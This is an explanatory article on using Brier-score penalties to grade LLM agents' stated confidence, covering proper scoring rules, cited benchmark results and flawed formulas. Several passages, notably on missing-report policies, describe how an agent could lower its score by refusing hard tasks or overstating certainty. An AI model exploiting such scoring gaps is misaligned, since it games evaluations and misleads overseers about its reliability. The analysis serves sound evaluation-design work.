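# Brier-score penalties for miscalibrated confidence in grading LLM agents

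## What a Brier penalty is and why a grader adds one

A Brier penalty is a deduction from an AI agent's score that grows with the gap between the agent's stated confidence and the outcome. The agent submits its answer with a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the grader will judge the answer correct. The grader checks the answer, squares the difference between that estimate and the verdict (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), and subtracts the result from the score. The penalty is zero when the agent was certain and right, and largest when it was certain and wrong. It is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who proposed the squared difference in 1950 as a way to check probabilistic weather forecasts.

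Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe a large language model (LLM) agent as a system that breaks a goal into a plan, calls outside tools, retrieves documents, keeps a memory and works through many steps. They worry that an agent can make confident, irreversible mistakes early, before any checker catches them, so whoever deploys it has to know when to trust it. A pass rate isn't enough for this, because it gives the share of tasks that succeed without identifying which piece of work needs a second look.

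Suppose a coding agent must repair a fault in a program, and hidden tests decide whether the repair works. The confidence, c, is the agent's stated probability that its repair will pass. The outcome, y, is the grader's verdict, which is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The success probability, p, is the true chance of passing given what the agent knows when it reports c. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that the verdict is fixed once the answer exists, so in that sense the chance is already 0 or 1. But an agent with limited information or computing time can still be unsure which, and p refers to that uncertainty.

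### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

Most benchmarks don't use c. They give 1 point for a task with y = 1 and 0 otherwise, so a wrong answer scores the same as a blank. An agent therefore gets a higher expected score by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. For example, submitting a patch with a 10% chance of working earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting that the agent found no fix earns 0.

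Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a short proof of this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Suppose the agent is choosing from a finite list of possible answers, at least one of which is correct. Then, whatever the agent believes, some answer on the list must have a probability above zero of being correct. Submitting that answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining has an expected score of zero, so abstaining is never the best choice.

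In their measurements on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and left 2.6% unanswered. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and left 63.2% unanswered. Ranking the two by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

The same incentive affects developers, because a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject a change that reduces errors but also lowers accuracy. Kalai and colleagues tested such a change on four leading models. They had each model answer every question twice and made it abstain whenever its two answers disagreed. This cut errors in all four models, but it also cut accuracy, which fell from 0.71 to 0.61 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When they subtracted one point for each wrong answer, the same change raised Gemini's score from 0.43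 to 0.52.

SimpleQA is typical of prominent benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues examined ten, and only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even that one's rubric could score "I don't know" below a passable reply containing factual errors. SWE-bench, the benchmark on their list closest to agent work, consists of 2,294 software problems from GitHub and gives a broken patch the same score as an admission of doubt.

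One remedy is to subtract a fixed amount for each wrong answer, so that guessing raises the agent's expected score only when its confidence is above some threshold. With a Brier penalty, the grader instead asks the agent to state its confidence and scores that number.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A grader who collects an agent's confidence estimates wants them to be calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches the success rate. The statistician A. P. Dawid gave the strict definition in 1982 using a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if, for every value t, it rains on about a fraction t of the days with a forecast of t. For an agent, this means succeeding on about 70% of the tasks where it states a confidence of 0.7.

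Calibration can only be judged across many forecasts, and a calibrated agent can still be of little use. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that answers every question wrongly and states a confidence of 0 each time, so its calibration error is zero. A more ordinary agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and reports 0.7 on every one is also calibrated, but its reports don't help someone decide which repairs to inspect.

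The Brier score is the squared gap (c − y)² between the agent's stated confidence c and the outcome y (1 for success, 0 for failure), averaged over tasks. Lower is better. An agent that states 0.7 scores 0.3² = 0.09 on that task if it succeeds and 0.7² = 0.49 if it fails. Stating 0.5 scores 0.25 either way, and full confidence in a failed answer scores 1, the worst possible value. Unlike a measure of calibration alone, the Brier score also improves when an agent gives high numbers to the tasks that succeed and low numbers to those that fail.

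The score becomes a Brier penalty when a grader subtracts it from another measure, usually accuracy. The simplest combined reward for a task is y − λ(c − y)². The penalty weight λ is the most points the penalty can subtract, on a scale where a correct answer earns one point. The examples below use λ = 1.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that the verification of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, largely because people could not agree on a scale of goodness. To address this, he proposed a formula that adds up the squared errors over all possible outcomes, which for rain means one error for "rain" and another for "no rain". An agent that gives 0.7 to success implicitly gives 0.3 to failure. If it succeeds, both numbers are off by 0.3 and the original formula yields 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. With two outcomes,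 the original formula always gives twice the value of the one used here, so its scores run from 0 to 2. Anyone comparing published Brier scores should check which formula they use, since one score can be half of another only because the formulas differ.

*A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988) lists the Brier score among the most widely used scores for rain-probability forecasts, with the US National Weather Service using a slightly modified version.

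A Brier penalty suits grading because it is a strictly proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. It is proper if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), statisticians developed these rules during the 1970s into a principled way of assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology, and into a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. The link to subjective probability is useful here because a grader can't observe the agent's true probability p, but it can score reports so that the agent minimizes its expected penalty by reporting p.

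### What the penalty costs on average

A few lines of algebra show that the Brier score is strictly proper. Let the true chance of success be p and the report be c. With probability p the task succeeds and the penalty is (1 − c)². With probability 1 − p it fails and the penalty is c². The expected penalty is therefore

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c².

Multiplying out gives p − 2pc + pc² + c² − pc². The two pc² terms cancel, which leaves c² − 2pc + p. Adding and subtracting p² then completes the square:

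(c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first part, (c − p)², is the penalty for misreporting. It is zero when c equals p and positive otherwise. Because the difference is squared, an agent that understates its chances gets the same penalty as one that overstates them by the same amount. The second part, p(1 − p), doesn't depend on c, so it applies even to an agent that reports its chances honestly.

For an agent whose true chance is 0.7, the possible reports work out as follows.

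| Stated confidence | Penalty if correct | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty | Part due to misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The right-hand column shows that an honest report gives the best expected score, but a small exaggeration lowers it only slightly. Reporting 0.8 when the honest value is 0.7 lowers the score by an average of 0.01 points, compared with the full point earned for a correct answer. The reduction grows with the square of the exaggeration, reaching 0.09 points when the agent reports 1.0.

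A Brier penalty strongly deters bluffing but only weakly deters small exaggerations, which are also hard to see in the results. If an agent succeeds on seven tasks in ten, reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 lowers its penalty by 0.05 on each success and raises it by 0.15 on each failure. A grader comparing the two reports on the same tasks would need roughly 340 tasks before the average increase in penalty reached twice its standard error.

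Even an honest agent has an expected penalty, which is largest, at 0.25, when its chance of success p is 0.5 and falls to 0.0475 when p is 0.95. Two equally honest agents will therefore have different expected penalties if one faces tasks with less certain outcomes, so a high Brier score is not in itself evidence of misreporting. The formula is also symmetrical, so an agent that correctly reports a 5% chance of success has the same expected penalty, 0.0475, as one that correctly reports 95%. A grader who also wants the work done therefore subtracts the penalty from accuracy instead of ranking agents by the penalty alone.

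With λ = 1, the combined reward gives an honest agent an expected reward of p − p(1 − p), which simplifies to p². The patch with one chance in ten had an expected reward of 0.1 under plain accuracy. It now has an expected reward of 0.01 if the agent reports 0.1, and −0.8 if the agent claims to be certain. A blank with confidence 0 still earns 0, so even a very poor guess scores better than abstaining if the agent reports its confidence honestly. The penalty removes most of the gain from such a guess and heavily penalizes the agent for presenting it as certain.

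Kalai and colleagues object that in many applications it is better to withhold a doubtful answer than to give it with a low confidence, particularly when users ignore such warnings. This objection is strong when a patch goes live without anyone reading the confidence c. It is much weaker when a person or a program sends everything below some confidence to review, because a rough answer marked 0.1 gives more information than a blank.

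### Ranking agents and training them

A grader can put the penalty to work in an evaluation or in training, and it acts differently in each.

In an evaluation, a Brier penalty can change how models rank, and the SimpleQA figures give a rough idea of how much. Kalai and colleagues did not collect a confidence for each answer in that comparison, but suppose both models had given a confidence of 1 to every question they answered and 0 to every question they left blank. With λ = 1, a correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0. GPT-5-mini would then average about −0.05 and o4-mini about −0.56, reversing their order by accuracy.

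An agent has to know the scoring rule for the rule to change its conduct during the test. Kalai and colleagues note that graders have traditionally applied error penalties at the scoring stage, where the model never sees them. They propose stating the rule in the question, and their results suggest that models do respond. When told in the prompt that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini left 1.5% of questions unanswered, down from 63.2%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, above the 20.2% that o4-mini reached under the same instructions. That experiment concerned abstaining, not stated probabilities, but the same probably holds for both, since an agent that doesn't know its confidence counts has no particular reason to report it carefully.

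A penalty that no current model has been told about can still affect future models, though more slowly than a disclosed one. Developers choose data, architectures and algorithms with benchmark scores in mind.

A proper rule makes it worthwhile for an agent to report its best estimate of p, but it can't make that estimate good. When Kalai and colleagues announced stakes equivalent to losing three or nine points per wrong answer, all four models they tested finished below zero without the double-answer check, so each would have done better by abstaining every time. Lin and colleagues found a similar weakness in agents working through tasks of up to 50 steps. Across four models, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline based only on how far along the task was.

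Training might give a grader a reason to add a Brier penalty. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts, each attempt gets a reward, and small adjustments to the model make the better-rewarded attempts more likely. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and an abstention gets the same reward as an error. Damani and colleagues added a Brier term by training a language model on the reward y − (c − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the confidence the model states after its reasoning. Both the answer and the stated confidence then affect the adjustments. Nobody has to explain this rule to the model during training, because the reward acts on the model directly.

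A fault in the formula is also more serious in training than in evaluation, where it misranks some agents. In training, repeated updates push the model toward whatever behavior the formula scores too highly.

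## Deciding what the confidence refers to and how to collect it

A Brier penalty compares the stated confidence c with the outcome y, so the grader's designer has to decide what y records before asking the agent for c. For a factual question, y usually records whether the final answer is correct, while for an agent's task it more often records whether the whole task passes its verifier, such as a hidden test suite. A coding agent may diagnose a fault correctly and still submit a patch that breaks something else. If the agent reports 0.9 confidence in its diagnosis but y records whether the patch passes, the penalty doesn't measure how well calibrated the agent was about the diagnosis.

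*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) defines the event for coding agents as whether an agent built on a given model succeeds at the whole task. The forecast depends on the information available when the question is asked, and a second copy of the model can make it while reviewing the first copy's work. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) also scores a single confidence number against the success of the entire trajectory (the full sequence of the agent's observations and actions). Lin and colleagues show that well-calibrated confidence in each step doesn't guarantee well-calibrated confidence in the whole, so a grader who wants the agent's confidence in the whole trajectory should ask for it directly.

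Strictly, the agent is forecasting the grader's verdict, which can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and it agreed with human experts on 90–95% of a checked sample. Suppose a judge errs on 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. An agent that is certain of its answer should then report 0.9, the chance that the judge will accept it. Its expected penalty is 0.09, compared with 0.10 if it reports 1. Cruder graders add more noise. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, checked two graders of short factual answers against adjudicated labels for 240 replies. A language model agreed with 97.1% of the labels, and a program that matched text against accepted answers agreed with 83.8%. The request for confidence should therefore name the verifier, as in "the probability that your patch passes the hidden tests".

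### One option or all of them

When a question has fixed options, the grader can ask for a confidence in the chosen option only or for a probability on every option. Brier's original formula scores the full list of probabilities. Suppose there are four options, and agents X and Y both choose A with a confidence of 0.7. Agent X puts the remaining 0.3 on B, while agent Y puts 0.1 on each of B, C and D.

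| Correct option | Chosen option only, X or Y | All options, agent X | All options, agent Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.32 |
| C or D | 0.49 | 1.58 | 1.32 |

Scoring only the chosen option always gives X and Y the same result. Under the full version, X gets a lower penalty than Y when B is correct, because X had narrowed the question to two options, and a higher one when C or D is correct. The two versions also have different scales. An agent that gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75 under the full version, while an agent that picks at random and reports 0.25 confidence averages 0.1875 when only the chosen option counts.

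A less obvious difference is that the shorter version lets the agent pick the event being scored. Agent X gives option C no chance of being correct, so it could select C, report 0 and expect no penalty, while its honest choice of A has an expected penalty of 0.21. It can't do this under the full version, where it makes no selection. A grader who scores only the chosen option needs to include accuracy in the reward, or at least in the report, to make such answers unattractive.

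In the *WORLDREASONER* benchmark (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026), agents forecast real events using only evidence dated before a simulated forecast date. Multiple-choice questions are scored by the squared gap between confidence and outcome for the selected option alone. Chi and colleagues call this "a reduced multiclass scoring rule" and explain that their interface records only the selected answer and its confidence.

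For their yes/no questions, they score the probability of "yes" instead. With two outcomes, this gives the same penalty as scoring the chosen answer, as long as the agent and the grader agree on which probability is being reported. An agent that answers "no" with a confidence of 0.8 has given "yes" a probability of 0.2, so its penalty is 0.04 if the correct answer is "no". If the grader mistakes the 0.8 for the probability of "yes", the penalty becomes 0.64.

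Of WorldReasoner's 345 questions, the 61 about quantities and time frames get an accuracy score but no Brier score. A grader could compute a Brier score for the quantity questions by turning each into a yes/no event. Chi and colleagues count a point estimate as correct when it falls within 10% of the true value, and an agent can state the probability that its estimate does. Most agent work also has to be turned into yes/no events. For example, a grader can't list every possible patch and ask for a probability on each, so it asks only for the probability that the agent's patch passes the tests.

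### When to ask

Kaddour and colleagues compared confidence reports from before and after the work on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding software repairs. Before any attempt, the model saw the task description and could read the program's files but not run or change anything. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch. In a third condition, it reviewed the patch with instructions to look for bugs before giving a number. The Brier scores for the three conditions were as follows:

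| When the model reported | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| After, reviewing the patch | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| After, looking for bugs first | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| *Share of tasks solved* | *35%* | *22%* | *27%* |

For all three models, early reports separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews did, even though the reviewer could see the finished patch. For Claude, a randomly chosen success had a 64% chance of getting higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure when the model reported early, and a 55% chance when it reviewed the patch. The differences are not statistically significant, and one model had only 22 successes to analyze. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch raises the reviewer's confidence. On one task, a model gave 45% beforehand, citing the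 risk that it would not find an exact setting name. It gave 82% after seeing a tidy implementation, but the patch failed.

The bug-finding prompt produced the lowest Brier score for every model. It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence by about the same amount on good patches (0.11) as on bad ones (0.12), so a grader could get the same benefit by rescaling the confidence reported under the ordinary prompt. But Claude's confidence fell by 0.16 on bad patches and 0.08 on good ones, which suggests that it found real bugs, although with so few tasks this too could be chance. The prompt raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. None of the reviewers could run code, so these results may understate what an agent knows after running its own tests.

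When to ask the agent for its confidence depends on how the report will be used. A report made before the work starts helps someone decide whether to give the agent the task, and it refers to any attempt the agent might make. A report made after the work ends helps someone decide whether to accept a particular patch. Graders can also ask during the work, though this raises other problems. They shouldn't pool reports from different moments into one Brier score.

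### Scale and rounding

Rounding confidence reports has little effect on the Brier score. Rounding to whole percentages changes an honest report by at most 0.005, and the expected penalty rises by the square of that change, at most 0.000025. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 changes the report by at most 0.05, which adds at most 0.0025 to the expected penalty and about 0.0008 on average if the true probabilities are evenly spread. *I-CALM* (2026), a study of how to get models to withhold doubtful answers, uses a prompt that requires confidence to four decimal places. That extra precision could reduce an honest agent's expected penalty only negligibly compared with whole percentages.

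A bigger problem is that models use few of the available values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a whole number from 0 to 100 on multiple-choice, mathematics and common-misconception questions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values, and its three most common values made up 78–92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Its average penalty on those questions was 0.21, and reporting 79 instead would have reduced it to about 0.17. The difference of 0.044 is more than 17 times the most that rounding to tenths could add to the average penalty.

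A coarser scale seems to help a little. Dai and Wang compared five scales and found that 0–20 gave the best metacognitive efficiency, which measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers after adjusting for task difficulty. Moving from 0–100 to 0–20 raised it from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. They tested short questions, so the gain may not carry over to long agent tasks, but trying the scale carries little risk because rounding to steps of 0.05 adds at most 0.0006 to an honest agent's penalty. Unusual ranges are a worse choice because models don't reliably stay within them. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 8.6% and 21.2% of replies, depending on the model, fell clearly outside the range.

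The wording of the confidence question also affects the answers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tried seven versions, changing the scale, replacing "confidence" with "probability" or "certainty", and offering verbal labels such as "almost certain". Reported confidence was less stable under these changes (0.913 on the study's robustness measure) than when only the prompt for the answer changed (0.986). *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) tested models that grade other models' answers and got the best results from a 0–100 scale combined with a prompt that let the model discuss its uncertainty while reasoning. No single format was best across these studies. A grader should try a few on spare tasks, look at which numbers the agents report, and then give every agent the same request.

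### Stating the rule in the prompt

GPT-5-mini left far fewer questions unanswered once Kalai and colleagues told it that only correct answers counted, which suggests that models adjust to a stated scoring rule. But in later experiments, described in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found little adjustment. They told models that a correct answer would earn 1 point, an abstention would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose between 0.1 and 100 points. At a loss of 100, answering is worthwhile only above about 99% confidence, yet the models kept answering almost every question and their stated confidence barely changed.

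The models' steady confidence suits a grader that collects probabilities, because an honest estimate shouldn't depend on how heavily errors are penalized. The models failed at the next step, turning the estimate into a decision. When Wang and colleagues applied the right cutoff to the stated confidences instead of leaving the decision to the models, average scores under large penalties improved for all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions.

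Moon separated the effect of a stated abstention rule from the effect of the wording around it. The rule told 12 versions of small open models to abstain if their probability of being correct was below a stated cutoff. With the cutoff at 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Moon suggests that whether a rule rewards abstaining at all matters more than the size of the reward. This may explain the apparent conflict with the GPT-5-mini results, since the instruction to that model removed the reward altogether.

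These experiments concern penalties for wrong answers, so they are only indirect evidence about a stated Brier rule. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected probabilities without mentioning the rule to the models. Its benchmark has 200 private questions with four options each. Models state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and the prompt defines 100 as certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess. Defining particular values this way can make models report them more often. On questions designed to be unknowable, models fell back on 25 even when they got more than one in four right.

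Stating the formula takes a sentence or two and gives the agent a fair chance to respond to it, so there is little reason to leave it out. But a grader can't assume that the agent will follow it. The same message should also include the rule for a missing confidence number, because that rule can change the agent's best strategy.

### Missing and refused reports

An agent may fail to report a usable confidence because it refuses the task, runs out of space before reaching the number, writes "fairly sure", or gives 120 on a scale that ends at 100. A good prompt prevents some of these failures. In *I-CALM*, a model that says "I don't know" must also give its best guess and its confidence in that guess, so the grader still has a c to compare with y. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) counts empty or truncated direct replies as errors. That rule sets y, but a Brier grader would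 still need a value for c.

Excluding the item is the simplest policy and the easiest to exploit. Suppose an agent faces five tasks with a success probability of 0.95 and five with 0.5, and reports those probabilities as its confidence. Its expected Brier score is about 0.149. If it submits nothing usable on the harder five and the grader drops them, its expected score falls to 0.0475, although it has done half the work and its forecasts are no better. ffrench-Constant and colleagues chose not to exclude items because doing so would favor the models that refuse difficult questions most often. In their runs, GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time, while Anthropic's models almost always gave one.

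Another policy is to fill in 0.5 when the agent gives no confidence, which makes the penalty 0.25 whether the task succeeds or fails. An honest report never has a higher expected penalty than that, so an honest agent can't gain by withholding its confidence, but an overconfident agent can. Every Brier score in the SWE-bench Pro comparison above was higher than 0.25, so each of those models would have scored better by never giving a number.

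ConfidenceBench uses a third policy. When a reply is a refusal or the grader's program can't read it, the grader picks one of the four options at random and assigns it a confidence of 25%. The random answer is correct a quarter of the time, for a penalty of 0.75² = 0.5625, and wrong otherwise, for a penalty of 0.25² = 0.0625. The average is

0.25 × 0.5625 + 0.75 × 0.0625 = 0.1875.

An honest agent with no knowledge would expect exactly that penalty from guessing, so the rule is fair to such an agent, but it is too generous to one that knows something. The expected penalty for an honest attempt is p(1 − p), which equals 0.1875 at p = 0.25 and p = 0.75 and is higher between those values.

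| Success probability p | Honest attempt | Missing report filled in as 0.5 | Random answer at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

Under the Brier score alone, refusing therefore beats an honest attempt whenever p is between 0.25 and 0.75. An agent that picks the most likely of four options always has a p of at least 0.25, so this range includes every question on which p is above chance but below 0.75. The advantage of refusing peaks at 0.0625, when p is 0.5.

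There is no sign that any model exploited this. The prompt didn't disclose the rule, and most refusals were on questions asking for a particular word from a well-known text, where models usually cited copyright. Even GPT-5 Nano could have gained at most about 0.012 on its overall score compared with honest attempts. However, an agent that knew the rule, or was trained on it, could exploit it.

The 25% rule would work worse on open-ended tasks. A random patch almost never works, so assigning a confidence of 0.25 to a missing patch gives a Brier penalty of only 0.0625. An agent would then score better on average by submitting nothing than by making an attempt and honestly reporting its chance of success, p, whenever p is between about 0.07 and 0.93. A default of 0.5 doesn't create this problem.

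Whichever default a grader picks, it has to fix the set of scored items before the agents run and keep every item in the average, whatever the agents return. Exclusions are acceptable if they follow from a rule that the agents' replies can't influence. For example, Chi and colleagues drop a question for any model whose training data might extend past the date the question opened. That left 55 questions for GPT-5.4 and 118 for GPT-4o, so the two models' Brier scores come from different sets of questions, but neither model could improve its score by not answering.

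Accuracy should be reported with the Brier score for the same reason. If an agent has a 50% chance of answering each four-option question correctly, refusing every question under ConfidenceBench's rule would improve its expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.1875. But its expected accuracy would fall from 50% to 25%, or to zero if the grader gives no credit for random answers.

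## Checking that a scoring formula rewards honest confidence

A grader can check in a few minutes whether a scoring formula rewards honest confidence. Write f(c) for the reward when the agent states confidence c and its answer is correct, and g(c) for the reward when the answer is wrong. An agent with success probability p then has an expected reward of

p·f(c) + (1 − p)·g(c).

You can test the formula by setting p to 0.3, computing this value for every c from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and finding the c with the highest result, then repeating with p at 0.7. The formula passes if the highest result is at c = 0.3 in the first case and c = 0.7 in the second, with no ties. A spreadsheet with 101 rows is enough. If the agent can also abstain or leave out its confidence, the comparison should include the reward for doing so.

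Testing two values of p is better than testing one because a bad formula can pass at a single value by luck. The value 0.5 is a poor choice because some bad formulas give every report the same expected reward there. A formula could still pass at 0.3 and 0.7 and fail elsewhere, but *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that covers every p. Let f′(c) and g′(c) be the slopes of the two functions, and suppose f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c both equal h(c) for every c between 0 and 1. The slope of the expected reward is then h(c) × (c − p). If h(c) is always negative, the expected reward rises until c reaches p and falls afterwards, so only the honest report maximizes it.

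Adding a constant to both f and g, or multiplying both by the same positive number, doesn't change which report is best. Neither does adding a fixed bonus for a correct answer, because the expected bonus is the same whatever the agent reports. The combined reward y − λ(c − y)² therefore passes the test for any positive λ. Plain accuracy, with f = 1 and g = 0, fails because every report ties. The test takes p as given, so it can't show whether the agent would gain by answering wrongly on purpose, which depends on λ.

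### Three rules that pass

The Brier rule has f(c) = −(1 − c)² and g(c) = −c². Their slopes are 2(1 − c) and −2c, so both quotients in the condition equal −2.

Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened, so f(c) = ln c and g(c) = ln(1 − c). Both quotients equal −1/(c(1 − c)), which is negative for every c between 0 and 1.

The spherical rule divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(c² + (1 − c)²), so f(c) = c/√(c² + (1 − c)²) and g(c) = (1 − c)/√(c² + (1 − c)²). Both quotients equal −1/(c² + (1 − c)²)^1.5, so this rule passes too.

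The three rules differ most in how much they penalize a confident wrong answer. In this table, the spherical penalty is 1 minus the spherical reward, so 0 is the best value in every column.

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty | Spherical penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.999 |
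| 1 | 1 | infinite | 1 |

The Brier and spherical penalties can't exceed 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Raising the confidence in a wrong answer from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.17 to the Brier penalty and 2.30 to the logarithmic one. A single wrong answer with a confidence of 1 makes the average logarithmic penalty infinite, however well the agent does on its other tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro would often receive an infinite penalty, because it regularly claimed certainty about wrong answers in Dai and Wang's tests.

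A grader who uses the logarithmic rule can avoid infinite penalties by clipping reports, for example by treating every report above 0.99 as 0.99. This caps the penalty at 4.61, but the clipped rule fails the test near the ends of the scale. An agent with a success probability of 0.999 gets the same reward for any report from 0.99 upwards.

The Brier rule's bounded penalty is a weakness when rare failures matter. Suppose an agent has a success probability of 0.99 but reports 0.999, understating its risk of failure tenfold. This adds 0.00008 to its expected Brier penalty and 0.014 to its expected logarithmic penalty. Even after rescaling the two rules to give the same penalty at c = 0.5, the logarithmic increase is about 60 times larger. The logarithmic rule is better for an agent that can delete a company's data, as long as the grader has enough tasks to observe rare failures. For a benchmark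 of a few hundred tasks on which models often claim certainty, the Brier rule gives a much steadier average.

The spherical rule behaves almost like the Brier rule. When p is 0.7, reporting 0.8 lowers the expected spherical reward by 0.0097, compared with 0.01 under the Brier rule. A grader therefore gains little by choosing the spherical rule, and its formula is harder to explain in a prompt.

### Formulas that look reasonable and fail

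The first five formulas below all penalize confident errors, but only the Brier penalty in the last row gives an agent its best expected score when it reports its true confidence.

| Formula | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Best report at p = 0.3 | Best report at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | −(1 − c) | −c | 0 | 1 |
| Win or lose c points | c | −c | 0 | 1 |
| Squared penalty for wrong answers only | 0 | −c² | 0 | 0 |
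| c points if correct, a one-point fine if wrong at 0.8 or above | c | −1 if c ≥ 0.8, otherwise 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy multiplied by confidence, minus the Brier penalty | c − (1 − c)² | −c² | 0.45 | 1 |
| Brier penalty | −(1 − c)² | −c² | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If the reward is the negative of the absolute error, |c − y|, its expected value is −p + (2p − 1)c, a straight line in c. The line slopes upward when p is above 0.5 and downward when p is below 0.5, so the best report is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. At p = 0.7, an agent that honestly reports 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42, while one that claims certainty has an expected penalty of 0.30.

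Squaring the error rewards honest confidence because the mean minimizes expected squared error, and the mean of an outcome that is either 0 or 1 is p, the probability that it is 1. The median minimizes expected absolute error, so a penalty based on absolute error instead rewards reporting whichever of 0 and 1 is more likely.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an absolute-error penalty for future work. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to agree with wrong answers that a user suggested, and measured whether this damaged its calibration. The calibration error on 1,000 questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be chance. To prevent such damage, Sahoo suggests subtracting the absolute gap between the model's confidence and the correctness of its answer. Sahoo notes that the resulting term is highest when the two match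 exactly, but the model has to choose its confidence before the outcome is known.

The original model in that study answered 55.6% of the questions correctly. If it couldn't tell the easy questions from the hard ones, its average absolute-error penalty would be 0.494 if it always reported a confidence of 0.556, but only 0.444 if it always reported 1. Sahoo did not test the proposal, but by this arithmetic it would encourage the overconfidence it was meant to prevent. Squaring the error would fix this. Tan and colleagues find the same fault in a published training method that rewards a small absolute gap between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy.

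A rule that awards c points for a correct answer and deducts c points for a wrong one is the absolute-error rule with a one-point bonus for each correct answer. The bonus doesn't affect the best report, so this rule also pushes confidence to 0 or 1. When p is above 0.5, the extra points that higher confidence earns on correct answers outweigh, on average, the extra points it loses on wrong ones. The rule is easy to mistake for a sound one because it penalizes confident errors more than hesitant ones.

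Readers may not be able to tell from a short description of a benchmark whether it uses this linear rule. RadLE 2.0, a radiology benchmark from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, has models diagnose 200 cases and rate their confidence from 0 to 4. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a correct diagnosis with high confidence earns full points, and a wrong one with high confidence loses the same number. "I don't know" scores 0. The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 per case.

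The linear rule fits this description, but so does the combined reward y − (c − y)² multiplied by 10. Both give 10 points for a certain and correct answer, −10 for a certain and wrong one, and 0 for a confidence of 0. The points for the middle levels decide whether the benchmark rewards honesty. If the five levels stood for confidences of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the two rules would assign these points:

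| Level | Linear rule, correct | Linear rule, wrong | Combined reward, correct | Combined reward, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 4.4 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 5 | −5 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | −7.5 | 9.4 | −5.6 |
| 4 | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |

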